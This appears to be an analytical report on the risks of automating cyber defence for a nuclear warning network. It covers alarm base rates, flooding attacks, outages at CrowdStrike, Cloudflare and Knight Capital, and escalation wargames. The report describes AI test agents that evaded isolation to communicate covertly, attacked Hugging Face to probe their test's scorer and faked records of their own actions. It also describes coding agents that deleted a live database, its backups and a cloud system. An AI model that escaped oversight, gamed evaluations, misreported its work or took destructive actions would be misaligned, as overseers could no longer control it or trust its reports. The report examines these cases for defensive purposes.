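*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical example to explain a problem that more computing power does not solve. In the example, a test is 99 percent accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

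For intrusions, the calculation is

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

where I is an intrusion and A an alarm. Suppose the software at the gateway checks 10 million events a day, of which 10 are hostile. It detects 99 percent of the hostile events and raises a false alarm for 0.01 percent of the harmless ones. About 1,000 false alarms then accompany 10 true ones, so roughly 1 percent of alarms are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 84 hours a day, enough to occupy four operators around the clock.

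If an attacker multiplies the false alarms by ten, the share of alarms that are real falls to about 0.1 percent, and reviewing them all takes about 834 hours of work a day. The attacker needs only 9,000 extra events a day, or about one every ten seconds, if each one reliably sets off an alarm. These events add less than 0.1 percent to the traffic, so a monitor that looks only for a surge in total traffic would probably miss them.

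Four operators can review 48 alarms an hour, but the flood produces 417. If they review alarms in the order they arrive, a real alarm arriving one hour into the flood will wait nearly eight hours.

Detecting more of the real attacks barely increases the share of alarms that are real. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 percent of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58 percent if it caught 70 percent of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion.

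A closed nuclear network probably sees fewer attacks than this, which makes each alarm less likely to be real. If the gateway faced 10 hostile events a year instead of 10 a day, only about one alarm in 37,000 would be real. A closed network's traffic may be more regular and set off fewer false alarms, but no public data show which effect is larger.

### Exhausting the people

Civilian security teams already receive more alerts than they can investigate properly. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites estimates that a typical company's team may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. Spending five minutes on each would take about 35 full-time analysts. The paper puts the gap between what detectors find and what analysts can handle at an order of magnitude.

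*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for AI agents that sort alerts, cites the breach of the American retailer Target as a case in which security products raised the alarm but the warnings were lost among irrelevant alerts. The attackers did not need to create the irrelevant alerts, but an attacker who does can also choose when the real intrusion happens.

Staff may stop paying attention to alarms even when they have time to investigate them. Axelsson found no experiments on this among people who monitor for intrusions, so he drew on research in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He took this research to suggest that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. He also repeated the old advice that the best time to break into a building with a burglar alarm is during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An adversary could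 set off harmless alarms at the gateway for weeks before a crisis.

### When an alarm justifies isolation

Whether to isolate the gateway depends on the probability of an attack and on the harm that each possible mistake would do. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, C_F the cost of wrongly isolating the gateway, and C_M the cost of missing an attack. Isolating costs (1 − p)C_F on average, because it does harm only if there is no attack, and leaving the gateway connected costs pC_M. Isolation is therefore the better choice when

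$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

This assumes that isolation stops a real attack and does no additional harm while doing so.

On an office network, wrongly isolating one workstation might waste an hour of somebody's time, and missing an intruder might do 200 times as much harm. Isolation is then worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds about 0.5 percent, so a 1 percent chance justifies it. When the attacker floods the system with false alarms, the chance that any one alarm is real falls to 0.1 percent, and isolation is no longer worthwhile, even though the real attack has not changed.

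Wrongly isolating the gateway could hide a missile launch from the command centre, while missing an intruder could let them send the centre false warnings or block a president's order. The threshold for isolating the gateway depends only on the ratio between these harms. It is 9 percent if missing an attack is ten times worse than a wrong isolation, 50 percent if the two are equally bad, and 91 percent if a wrong isolation is ten times worse. Nobody has published a measurement of either harm, and both change during a missile alert.

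An alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real is below all three thresholds. The table assumes the same 10 hostile events a day and shows how much worse a missed attack would have to be for one alarm to justify isolation.

| False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time a day | Isolate if a missed attack is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.7 hours | 1 |
| 100 | 9% | 9 hours | 10 |
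| 1,000 | 1% | 84 hours | 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 834 hours | 1,010 |

Software that isolates the gateway at every alarm would cut off the radar about 1,000 times a day even without an attacker's interference, while software that follows the rule might never act on a single alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, but at the gateway any wait also gives an intruder more time.

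The solution is to gather more evidence. If an independent check is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not there is an attack, a positive result would raise the probability of an attack from 1 percent to about 50 percent. During the flood, the same result would raise it from 0.1 percent to only about 9 percent. If the check is a phone call to a technician, the flood also makes the wait longer.

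### Hundreds of attackers at once

AI agents could make it easy to attack from many directions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 joined the attack.

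The attack grew within hours. Early on 11 July, one agent found that it could upload a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server reveal unrelated data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds stopped other work to join in. By the afternoon, one of them was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked, not to overwhelm anyone. But the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to analyse themselves. They spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, and still had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". At least 96 transcripts also contained faked records of what an agent had done, and the software used to find the fakes missed some. All the fakes the investigators found were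 small tests.

This evidence is about investigating an attack afterwards rather than stopping one, and Hugging Face did cut the agents off on 13 July. Hugging Face is also on the open internet, and hundreds of agents would find it much harder to reach a closed gateway. But they might well reach a commercial satellite operator whose links carry nuclear traffic. Once one agent finds a weakness there, the operator may have to sort through hundreds of intruders, any of which could be a serious threat.

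### Overloaded leaders

Too much information can also overwhelm the leaders the network serves, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They write that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can digest them. AI could therefore contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying ordinary human errors of judgement, even if it didn't launch or recommend anything.

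They add that accurate information would not be enough. Slovic and Lin report a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would shorten. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent when it would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent.

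The respondents had explicit casualty figures, so false information can't explain the result. This supports the claim that people can judge poorly even when their facts are accurate. But the experiment compared choices rather than amounts of information, and it tested members of the public, so it does not measure how a large number of reports would affect a president.

For the radar site, the argument means that operators can't solve the problem by passing every alarm to the command centre, because staff there would have to read thousands of reports. If the operators pass on only some alarms, they or their software decide which ones the command centre doesn't see.

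### Filtering the alarms

Software can sort alarms much faster than people. If a language model took ten seconds per alarm, the flood of about 10,000 alarms a day would take 28 hours of computing, which two copies could handle. Human operators would need more than 100 eight-hour shifts. Flooding is therefore a good reason to automate the review of alarms, but not necessarily the isolation that might follow.

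*CORTEX* describes systems that already triage security alerts. One, called AACT, learns from analysts' past decisions, closes alerts that look harmless and passes on the critical ones. Such systems have reportedly reduced workload meaningfully while missing few real attacks. But success with ordinary alerts doesn't show how well they would handle decoys an adversary designed to keep them busy.

Improving the detector has a similar limitation. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.01 to 0.001 percent would remove 900 of the gateway's 1,000 ordinary false alarms, but it might remove none of the attacker's 9,000, because the attacker built that traffic to look hostile. Grouping identical alarms works better if all 9,000 come from one source, because an operator can then handle them together. An attacker can avoid this by varying the source and the method, which a large group of agents might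 do without trying.

A better filter looks for related alarms. *I2C-GRPO* (2026), a study of AI agents that sort alerts about denial-of-service attacks, points out that a single alert may reveal only one stage of a larger attack, so a defender has to link evidence across alerts and over time. Its agents request one piece of evidence at a time and, after each result, either request more or give a verdict. At the gateway, an odd login, a new outside address and a large transfer might each look harmless but together suggest theft.

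Attackers can make those links harder to see by using a computer's own legitimate commands. *Cutting the Fuse* warns that tools that rank alerts by statistics, such as how rare an event is, often handle this technique badly. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as real detections. During a flood, this analysis might reveal a pattern in the decoys, but the operators wouldn't have time for it.

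### Limiting the rate

A rate limit stops the flood from reaching the operators, at the price of discarding some alarms. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* uses a token bucket, which works like this:

1. The bucket gains tokens at a fixed rate, up to a maximum.
2. Each alarm that goes to an operator uses up one token.
3. When the bucket is empty, the sensor drops further alarms until new tokens arrive.

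If the bucket gains 40 tokens an hour, the four operators can keep up. But if 417 alarms arrive each hour and the sensor chooses among them at random, a real one has only about a 10 percent chance of getting through. The paper proposes choosing with an attack graph, a map of how separate steps can combine into a serious attack, so that the sensor keeps the alarms that form a threatening sequence. An attacker who knows the map could make decoys follow the same sequence, but that takes more effort than sending random noise. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* likewise aims to make the attacker work harder as the flood grows.

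Limits on what the defending software may do can create a new weakness. If the software has a cap on total blocking time, an attacker could use up that time with decoys and begin the real intrusion once the software is no longer permitted to block anything.

Limits on incoming traffic are risky too. A large missile attack would produce far more radar reports than a quiet week, so a limit based on quiet weeks could discard reports when they matter most. Engineers would have to exempt radar reports from the limit and verify that each one came from the radar, or an attacker could use the exemption to flood the system.

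### Reserved capacity and a reduced mode

Reserving capacity for vital links avoids some of these problems. Engineers could set aside part of the gateway's connection for radar reports, so that other traffic can't crowd them out. The site could also assign one operator only to gateway alarms. A flood elsewhere on the network wouldn't delay that operator, but a flood aimed at the gateway still could, because one person can review only 12 alarms an hour. There seems to be no published test of either arrangement in a nuclear network.

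The site could also plan a reduced mode of operation for times when nobody can sort the alarms. If the number of alarms passed a set limit, staff would switch on the backup line for the radar reports, suspend software updates and maintenance accounts, and stop the software from reacting to individual alarms. They would not have to work out which alarm was real before making these changes.

The decision rule supports entering the reduced mode if doing so does little harm. If entering it unnecessarily does one two-thousandth as much harm as missing an attack, the threshold is about 0.05 percent, and the probability that an alarm is real exceeds that even during the flood. Isolating the gateway for one minute at each alarm would not achieve the same thing, because the 1,010 alarms on a normal day would disconnect it for almost 17 hours.

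Staff need to practise working this way. RAND, a research organisation, studied non-nuclear military command for Britain's Foreign Office and recommended exercises in which staff work with degraded systems, as well as redundancy across commercial providers. The details would differ for nuclear forces, but the advice fits a site where someone has to switch on the backup line by hand.

A planned reduced mode also lets an attacker predict what a flood of alarms will achieve. Anyone who can produce enough alarms can force the site to stop its updates and rely on the backup, so the site must be able to operate that way for as long as the flood lasts. If the backup line can carry the radar reports for only an hour, the attacker only has to keep the flood going for more than an hour.

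## Whether speed makes errors worse

Fast automation can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. An ordinary mistake can reach every machine at once, two automated systems can drive each other to extremes, a correct action can break a dependent system, and an error can take full effect before anyone sees it. Companies outside the nuclear sector have suffered all four kinds of failure and have published far more about them than any nuclear force has.

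### One error on every machine

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent out new detection rules that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* says more than 8 million.) These were pattern-matching rules, separate from the company's AI models. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault:

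1. In February the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the code on each computer supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests, and the first rules of this type, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read it.
3. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value in that field. The program that checks rules before release passed it, because that program also assumed 21 values.
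4. Each computer tried to read a value that did not exist, and crashed.

The software loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Staff at first had to repair machines by hand, and about 99 percent of them were not back online until 29 July.

CrowdStrike concluded that it should have released the detection rules in stages, as it already did with its main software. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind on that software. The rules went out by a faster route without these precautions because the company wanted to keep up with new attacks. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* adds that an attacker could not have used the bug to take over a computer. On a nuclear network, however, a crash might do enough harm by itself.

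The same thing could happen at the radar site if the gateway and the backup line ran the same security product. The age and variety of NC3 equipment give some protection, since probably no single product runs on all of it, but modernisation may reduce that variety. Staff on a closed network can also test an update before they install it, whereas a commercial satellite company may accept updates automatically. The comparison understates the danger of slow recovery, because a warning network may have only 15 minutes for repairs, while an airline can survive ten days of them.

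### Two systems that drive each other

On 6 May 2010 an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

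A simplified model shows how this can run away. Let V be the volume in a given minute, B the volume from unrelated trading, and m the number of trades that follow from each contract the fund sells, including the sale itself. Then

$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,m\,V_t$$

If each sale leads to five trades, the volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If each leads to more than about 11, the volume grows every minute without settling, even if neither program malfunctions.

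The fund sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000, using both manual and automated trading. The fall in prices spread from futures to shares, and ForexLive (2010) cites Bloomberg data showing that American shares lost $862 billion in value in 20 minutes.

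Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly concluded that the fund's sale had triggered the crash. Their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices more than 60 percent away from their values moments earlier. The main indices still closed only about 3 percent down. An attacker may also have contributed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said helped cause the crash.

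Automated defenders could form a similar loop. Suppose software isolates one gateway and the traffic moves to a second. The software there mistakes the surge for an attack and isolates that gateway too, which pushes the traffic to a third.

This is less likely inside one government's network than in a market. Competing firms hide their trading programs from each other, but a government can test its own defenders together. This testing is harder where nuclear traffic crosses a commercial network whose owner chooses the defences. If two rival states automated hack-back, neither could test the two systems together.

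### A correct action that breaks something else

Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025 that involved an automated security tool. The tool uses a machine-learning model to classify each visitor to a site as a person or a program. It relies on a file of about 60 traits, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network.

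Cloudflare (2025) explains that at 11:05 UTC its engineers changed a database's permissions as part of work to improve security and reliability. The change worked as intended, but the query that built the file had relied on the old permissions to hide a second set of tables. The query now listed traits more than once, and the file grew past the software's limit of 200 traits. The software failed instead of continuing with the previous file, and visitors to the affected websites saw error pages.

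The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. People took until 14:30 to restore most traffic and until 17:06 to restore the rest, partly because the failure looked like an attack. Only some of the database had changed at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts elsewhere, also went down by coincidence. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that accidents in complex military AI can also be hard to tell from enemy interference.

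Some customers were still using an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that used these scores to block bots would have turned away real people. Wrong results from a defence that keeps running may be harder to notice than a crash.

WatersTechnology describes another example from the 2010 crash, in which trading firms' own safety thresholds made them withdraw from the market as prices fell. Each withdrawal protected the firm that made it, but together the withdrawals removed the buyers that everyone else needed.

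This kind of failure is the closest of the four to isolating the gateway, which may stop an intruder but also cuts off the radar reports. Engineers could easily miss a less obvious dependency in a system as old and patched together as NC3. But a closed network probably changes less often than Cloudflare's, which changes constantly, so such surprises would have fewer chances to occur.

### An error that finishes first

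Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 through a mistake that lasted 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm, starting on 27 July, installed new code in stages on eight servers that sent share orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

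When trading opened on 1 August, the signal made the eighth server run the old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the function once an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards. The server kept sending orders, and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so the old function started running on those too. The SEC faulted Knight for having no automatic halt and no procedures to guide staff in such an incident.

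Knight's staff noticed the error while it was still running, but a case from April 2026 was over too quickly for that. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to PocketOS's founder, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem itself. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports more than 30 hours of disruption and notes that others thought user error might be to blame. The company that hosted the database later recovered the data.

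Responsibility is even less clear in a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. PC Gamer's *The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention* relays a Financial Times report in which Amazon employees blamed an AI agent that chose to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. Amazon blamed an engineer's excessive permissions and said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region. Both explanations could be true, because an agent can only use excessive permissions if somebody grants them.

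A defender at the gateway would have less power to do permanent harm than the PocketOS agent if engineers enforced its permissions outside the software. It could still isolate a system before the operator noticed. Knight's loss was financial and investors could cover it, but a command centre couldn't recover the time it spent without warning data.

### What slowness costs

In these cases, people also failed to stop the error quickly. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so an automatic halt after one minute might have saved most of the money. That missing safeguard would have been more automation, though much simpler than the trading system.

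Other industries have relied on fast automatic protection for years. In a power grid, relays disconnect a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second, before the current can destroy equipment. Some F-16 fighters carry a system that takes control from the pilot and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving several lives. But these systems respond to physical quantities such as current and height, which are harder to fake than the signs of a network intrusion. Grid relays can also spread a blackout, because disconnecting one line shifts its load onto other lines.

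An automatic halt helped during the 2010 crash. FIA, a futures industry association, explains that CME, the exchange, had a mechanism that paused trading for five seconds if a chain of automatic sales threatened to push prices too low. New buyers could place orders during the pause. The pause began 28 seconds after 2.45, and futures prices then stabilised and began to recover. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME, told the US Senate that its markets had functioned properly. That may be true of the futures market, but a second crisis was then under way in individual shares, which CME's pause did not cover. The fund's program also kept selling until 2.51.

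Waiting is risky in cyber defence too. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both issued rapid updates because attackers change their methods quickly. In November 2026, according to the opinion newsletter AND Magazine's *Part 2*, American security agencies told organisations to patch newly discovered flaws immediately or disconnect the vulnerable systems. But Forlini's *A failure of implementation* (2026) reports that some patches for flaws found by AI were causing outages.

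The choice between waiting and hurrying depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that an update is faulty, k the chance that a trial on a few machines would reveal the fault, and a the chance that an attacker breaks into a waiting machine during the trial. If C is the harm from a crashed machine and D the harm from an intrusion, the trial is worthwhile when

$$q\,k\,C > a\,D$$

Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty, a trial catches nine faulty updates in ten, and a crash does as much harm as an intrusion. Delaying the update for a trial is then worthwhile if fewer than 9 in 10,000 of the waiting machines would suffer an intrusion during the delay. During a known wave of attacks, the intrusion rate could be much higher, in which case it would be better to install the update without waiting for a trial.

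Some engineers want to use AI agents to speed up recovery. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal to have agents respond first when a computer system fails and call a person only if they can't solve the problem. Hochstein, who studies software failures, regards this as handing control to some of the most complex software people have ever built. Simply halting the system adds far fewer ways for things to go wrong.

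### Staged release

The most direct remedy for the CrowdStrike failure is to send an update to a small group of machines and watch them before sending it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the affected machines, waited an hour, gone on to 10 percent and waited another hour, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 machines before anyone stopped it. The same schedule would delay the full release of a sound update by two hours.

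A trial finds only faults that appear while it is running. Knight installed its code over several days, but the orders that set off the old function didn't arrive until 1 August. Four earlier releases of CrowdStrike's rules had worked. At the radar site, a rule that fails only in the heavy traffic of a missile alert would pass any trial run on a quiet night.

A gradual trial can also fail to prevent an outage if engineers make a related change through a faster system. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare was gradually releasing protection against a serious flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025) explains that an internal testing tool did not work with the change. Engineers switched the tool off through a separate system that reached the whole network within seconds, and about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed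 for 25 minutes.

Attackers can exploit the delay when a patch is tried on some machines before the rest. Once released, the patch may reveal the flaw it fixes while the other machines are still vulnerable. An intruder on a trial machine could also crash it so that the engineers withdraw a good patch. The defender can reduce the first risk by keeping the patch secret until most machines have it, which is easier on a closed network than with a commercial product.

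### Limits and automatic halts

A limit on how often the system can act automatically would contain an error that has already got through. If twelve radar sites shared a rule allowing one automatic isolation every ten minutes, a faulty update could isolate only one gateway in the first ten minutes. The limit wouldn't delay the first isolation, but if three sites faced real intrusions at once, the third would have to wait 20 minutes. As with a cap on blocking time, an attacker could use up the allowance, in this case by faking an intrusion at an unimportant site.

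An automatic halt stops the software completely when its behaviour passes a limit. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, propose halts that trigger on measures such as the number of accounts a system has revoked and last until a person has reviewed what happened. They did not test the idea. Such a halt does not affect normal operation, but once triggered, it delays every further response until the operator has finished the review.

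CME's five-second pause was much shorter. It worked because buyers could respond in that time, but an advisory committee thought it might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The operator at the gateway would need far longer, though an independent sensor might supply new evidence within five seconds.

Designers also have to choose whether a halt leaves the network connected or disconnects it. sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that Cloudflare now prefers a third option, in which the software keeps using its last working settings. At the gateway, this would keep the reports flowing and the existing blocks in place. An attacker might still trigger the halt and then use a method that the old settings don't stop.

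Operators need a way to control the halt that doesn't depend on the failing network. During Cloudflare's November outage, most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their control panels, because the login page relied on a service that had failed. A switch at the radar site should therefore not send its commands through the gateway.

### Diverse software and tested rollback

Using different security products on the gateway and the backup line makes it less likely that one error will disable both. CrowdStrike's faulty rules crashed only Windows machines, so organisations that also used Mac or Linux computers still had some working machines. The benefit depends on the products failing independently, as it does with sensors that must agree.

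Real products are rarely fully independent. Cloudflare's old and new software both went wrong in November because they read the same faulty file. Kunertova recommends that NATO keep secondary systems for transmitting information and practise using them, which would also help reveal shared weaknesses. Using two different products doesn't slow an individual response, but staff have to test and patch both, and an attacker can search both for flaws. The attacker would still need a usable flaw in each to cut both lines.

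Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version that worked. Engineers should test the rollback before they release an update, because Knight's improvised rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight. They also need to store the earlier version where the software cannot access it. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live database, so one command deleted both. The hosting company now waits 48 hours before making a deletion permanent.

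Testing a rollback takes time before the release but can save time in an emergency. A radar site could keep a second gateway computer ready with the previous version and switch to it in seconds instead of spending 20 minutes on a rebuild. But the previous version may contain the flaw that the update fixed. An attacker who knows about it could make the new version appear to fail, wait for the site to switch back, and break in through the old version.

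## Whether a failed cyber defence could push a crisis towards nuclear use

There is no public case of a failed cyber defence bringing a state close to using nuclear weapons. It could happen in at least four ways, which at the fictional radar site would look like this:

- An intruder gets past the defence, and the government strikes first because it fears it will soon be unable to retaliate.
- The software isolates the gateway, and officers take the loss of radar reports for the start of an attack.
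- The software damages a satellite link or computer that another state relies on, and that state thinks it is under attack.
- False data gets through, or so many errors occur that people stop trusting true data, and leaders make a decision on that basis.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes three ways nuclear weapons could come to be used. In deliberate escalation, a state uses them as part of its strategy, for instance to avoid losing a war. In inadvertent escalation, conventional fighting turns nuclear although nobody meant it to. Accidental use happens without a decision to use the weapons, perhaps because of a misunderstood order or a broken safety mechanism. A failed cyber defence could contribute to all three.

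### The fear of being disarmed

Nuclear-armed states deter attacks by being able to strike back. Leaders who think they are about to lose that ability may feel pressure to use their weapons while they can. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that this pressure does not depend on whether the fear is justified. Acton thinks a frightened state would be more likely to use a few weapons to make its opponent back down than to try to disarm that opponent. The frightened state might also take smaller steps, such as dispersing its mobile missiles, that make nuclear use more likely later.

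Cyber attacks add to this fear because a skilful one may leave no sign. A state might not discover that something had blocked its launch orders until it tried to give one. Acton concludes that a state could rationally suspect an attack simply because it believes its opponent is good at hacking. If that suspicion is false, it can last much longer than a false warning of missiles, which ends when no missiles arrive.

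Acton doubts that a cyber attack could permanently cut a state off from its weapons. Nuclear-armed states probably have several communication systems, and with enough time they could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to send an order. An attack would at most be a "pause button", though a pause could be enough if missiles arrived during it.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how people react to such a weakness in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional country with a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. The teams wrote a plan for each crisis, and the players then answered surveys individually.

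The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams with an "exploit" had a way into the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop the neighbour launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with a "vulnerability" learned that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against their own NC3 and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis | Used the exploit in the second crisis |
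|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | None given |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | None given |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Among their players, 60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

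This is evidence against the idea that a vulnerable state will rush to strike first. Overconfidence did more harm. Teams often planned to combine the exploit with conventional strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces, and just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their second plan.

The vulnerability was still dangerous because it led many teams to give lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or to automate the launch, so that they could be sure of retaliating. One team authorised those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if there had been no nuclear attack. Under such a plan, if an autonomous defence wrongly isolated a gateway, a commander might mistake the isolation for an attack that permits a launch.

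With 115 teams split four ways, 21 percent of a group is only about six teams. The players included students, officers and nuclear experts, but no heads of government, and no live opponent reacted to their moves. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, so that a finding of no effect would be more convincing. The game is also an imperfect test of a failed defence. The players read about a weakness in a briefing, whereas officers at a command centre would see their radar reports stop. The weakness also threatened the players' ability to launch, not their warning of an attack.

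The finding about overconfidence is probably the most relevant to autonomous defence. An adversary who knows how to make the software isolate the gateway has something like the exploit in the game, and might plan more boldly as a result. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with more nodes and more paths between them, partly because attackers would be less sure of success.

### A lost link taken for an attack

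When the radar reports stop, officers have to judge whether an attack is the reason. Let A be an attack within a given hour and L the loss of the link. The odds of an attack after losing the link are

$$\frac{P(A \mid L)}{P(\neg A \mid L)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(L \mid A)}{P(L \mid \neg A)}$$

Suppose an attacker would cut the link half the time, and faults and mistaken isolations cut it in one hour in every 1,000. On an ordinary night, the chance of an attack in a given hour might be 1 in 10 million, and losing the link would raise it to about 1 in 20,000. In a crisis where officers already put the chance at 1 in 1,000, losing the link would raise it to about 1 in 3.

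If the software's mistakes made the link fail ten times as often, losing it during the crisis would raise the chance of an attack to only about 1 in 21. Officers would have less reason to panic, but they might also dismiss a real attack. The software could send a message over a separate line whenever it isolated the gateway, which would rule out a destroyed radar as the initial cause of the lost link, but an adversary could still have provoked the isolation to hide a launch.

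Acton cites interviews by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, in which military officers tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack. Acton calls the example dated because technology has made blackouts much less likely and the United States no longer delegates launch authority in advance. He also suggests that operators might blame hackers for a fault they were responsible for, but gives no example.

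In a more recent case, a serious fault did not cause a crisis. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that on 23 October 2010 a control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III intercontinental missiles for nearly 45 minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that five control centres sent regular electronic queries to check on the missiles, and that these queries got out of step and jammed the system.

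The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reports that crews received error messages and warnings that launch sites were down, and that staff hurriedly inspected the silos to check that nobody had broken in. The Air Force believed that a similar malfunction had occurred at two other bases a decade earlier. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command says that normal contact returned once crews isolated one of the control centres and shut it down. Isolation was the right response, but people needed about 45 minutes to work out what to isolate. Early explanations also differed, with Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) citing a power failure and officials citing faulty equipment.

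Accounts also differ on how serious the incident was. The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles (Associated Press, 2010). *Loss of Control*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, says that the control centre lost the ability to detect and cancel unauthorised launch attempts. These claims are compatible, because the first is about whether the missiles could be launched when ordered (the "always" half of the always/never requirement) and the second is about whether an unauthorised launch could be prevented (the "never" half).

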